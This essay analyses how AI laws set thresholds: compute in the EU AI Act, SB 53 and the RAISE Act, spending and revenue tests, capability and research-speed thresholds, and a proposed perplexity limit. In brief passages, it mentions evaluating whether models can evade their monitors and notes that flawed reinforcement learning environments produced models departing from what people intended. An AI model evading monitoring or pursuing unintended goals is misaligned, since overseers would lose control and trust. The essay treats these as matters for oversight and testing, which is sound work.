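The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to take extra steps, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold but only a fifth of the one California and New York use.

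Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. Under these criteria, developers should be able to find out early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them, using a simple test that outsiders can verify. A developer can calculate compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training text, but can't predict abilities this way because some appear unexpectedly during training.

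The weakness of a compute threshold is that better methods need less compute. Suppose lawmakers choose 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much can break into well-defended computer systems. Then someone finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10:

1. The same ability now takes 10²⁶ / 10 = 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The legal limit is still 10²⁶, so it is ten times too high for its purpose.
3. A developer who uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model as strong as an old one trained with 5 × 10²⁶, five times the limit, and the law does not apply to it.

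On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was not covered by regulation because of the compute threshold.

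When SB 53 was new, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models could cross the threshold as computing got cheaper and the law could spread to companies it was not meant for. Both problems can occur together, because cheaper computing could bring an ordinary model over the threshold while an efficient method keeps a dangerous one under it.

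Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. This would help for a while. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the time it takes for a tenfold cut to become out of date is

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or a little over 15 months. Estimates of this rate vary enormously, but with any steady improvement in methods, a fixed limit covers less and less of what it was meant to cover.

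McCandlish's figures also affect proposals for international agreements. Some would let researchers publish new methods freely and have inspectors watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that much smaller clusters are already enough, or may soon be. One reader replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the most dangerous abilities still require that much, inspectors have more time. Outsiders can't settle this because companies usually keep their training compute secret.

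### Other criteria and powers to update

Lawmakers knew that compute was an imperfect measure, so under the EU AI Act a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises automatically as models improve, but it could also cover the most advanced model when that model is harmless.

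The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make a change, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold every year, a threshold could become badly outdated even with annual reviews.

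Some legislators have based thresholds on spending instead of compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a bill in Michigan has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. But more efficient training methods reduce cost as well as compute, so a spending threshold has the same defect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed one special case. Because a small model can inherit much of a large one's ability through distillation, the bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

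A revenue test is also based on the assumption that dangerous AI will come from companies that already sell a lot. The test protects start-ups from paperwork, and the assumption has been a reasonable guess for language models. But a research laboratory that discovered a new paradigm before it had any products would face only the lighter duties, or none if its method also needed little compute.

California may soon rely less on these definitions. In November 2026, an official report recommended that the state set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It also proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not law. A cap on recursive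 self-improvement would also need its own definition, because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies and officials would have to decide how much to allow.

Lawmakers have to choose between acting on poor evidence and acting late. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice. They defend the law mainly as a way for the government to learn more about the risks, which it can do even with an imperfect threshold. But the government learns least about the models that the threshold leaves out.

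### Thresholds for what a model can do

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. In their safety policies, companies have set thresholds for abilities like helping to make biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, but lets each developer choose its own. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards. Developers only have to explain what, if anything, they do about catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as events that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

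Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research comes closest to defining a leap in progress itself. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from March 2025 measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute:

effective compute = actual compute × compute-equivalent gain

Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would reach the threshold if it could cause two years of such progress in one year. Two years of growth at that rate is a 1,225-fold increase (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A company could achieve a 1,000-fold increase with 10 times as much compute and methods that were 100 times as efficient. This threshold therefore includes gains from new ideas, which a compute limit leaves out.

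Effective compute is hard to measure. A method's gain can vary with scale and with the older model used for comparison, so two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether effective compute had grown 1,000-fold.

The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast by the company that knows its own research best, and it doesn't prove that AI has already doubled the pace of progress. METR's estimate of roughly a doubling at Anthropic doesn't prove this either, because its baseline was 2024 and 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024.

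A safety rule that applies only after a company has observed a change may take effect too late. If research runs at twice its old speed, a company that takes six months to confirm this will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Acting when it expects the change gives the company time to prepare.

But a rule based on what a company expects is subject to all the uncertainty of forecasting. One company may expect a speed-up and take precautions, while a competitor with the same evidence expects none and takes no precautions. A company also has mixed motives, because admitting that it has met a threshold can bring burdensome obligations, but fast progress is good news for investors, who were the audience for Anthropic's filing. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they see the underlying data and can publish what they find.

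### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He therefore wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards.

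Perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, can also be worked out directly from a model's probabilities. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the right one a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its perplexity is

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A better model that assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 to the right tokens would have a perplexity of (2 × 2 × 4)^(1/3), or about 2.5.

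Under the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The proposal makes progress in capability depend on progress in understanding, which no compute threshold does. However, better monitoring tools might meet the milestone without any new theory.

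Perplexity has one important advantage over compute as a measure of capability. If a more efficient method lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same, so the model still reaches a limit based on it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

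Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he had three objections to using loss as the limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

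| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but that one with a high loss may still be capable too.

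Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his point that changes to training can worsen the loss without weakening the model, with almost no downside for the developer. A company could also distort the loss unintentionally. If it switches to tokens that are twice as long, each token carries about twice as much information. A model with a loss of 0.9 per token would then have a loss of about 1.8, and its perplexity would rise from about 2.5 to 6, although it predicted the text as well as before. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but it would not stop a company from moving some of its text from pretraining to a later stage.

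The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica mentions that companies held back by the limit could also get round it by using the time to look for better training methods.

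Recent history supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Perplexity alone would have shown little progress during one of the fastest periods so far. A change of tokenizer or the small amount of test data might partly explain the flat loss, but the scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 do not depend on comparing losses across the tokenizer change.

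A limit could still slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose underlying networks had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, a cap on perplexity would leave a gain of about 5. Ivanov treats a halving as the most a cap could achieve, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't limit. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

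Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures cover reinforcement learning, but as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains, a benchmark score can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Anyone who sets a limit at, say, 160 points has to assume that the points mean roughly the same thing for future models as for past ones.

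### What each rule would notice

The rules differ most in how they would apply to a new paradigm, to an ability that appears suddenly in an otherwise ordinary model, and to steady progress.

| Rule | New paradigm | Sudden ability in an ordinary model | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Only if it needs a lot of compute | No | Yes, if it comes from more compute |
| EU designation by other criteria | Possibly, if officials learn of it in time | Possibly, after someone finds the ability | Yes |
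| Capability threshold | Yes, if the tests suit the new system | Only if someone has written a test for it | Yes, when a model reaches the threshold |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Yes, if Anthropic sees its research speed up | Only if the ability helps AI research | No, unless progress speeds up |
| Perplexity limit | No, if the system does not learn by predicting text | No, because loss can fall smoothly while an ability jumps | Yes for pretraining, no for reinforcement learning |

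Abilities that appear suddenly are a problem for every row of the table. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's perplexity graph. A company could therefore stay under an agreed limit and still be surprised by what its model could do. Broad testing by outsiders offers some protection, because they may think of abilities the developer did not.

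Compute and perplexity limits are suited to general AI that comes from larger and better-trained language models, and would do little if it comes from something else, as some sceptics expect. Steven Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system might take only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. A limit low enough to cover such a system would also cover GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and many harmless models since. A regulator who takes Byrnes's view seriously would have to identify the new system by its capabilities, and might have little time to do so.
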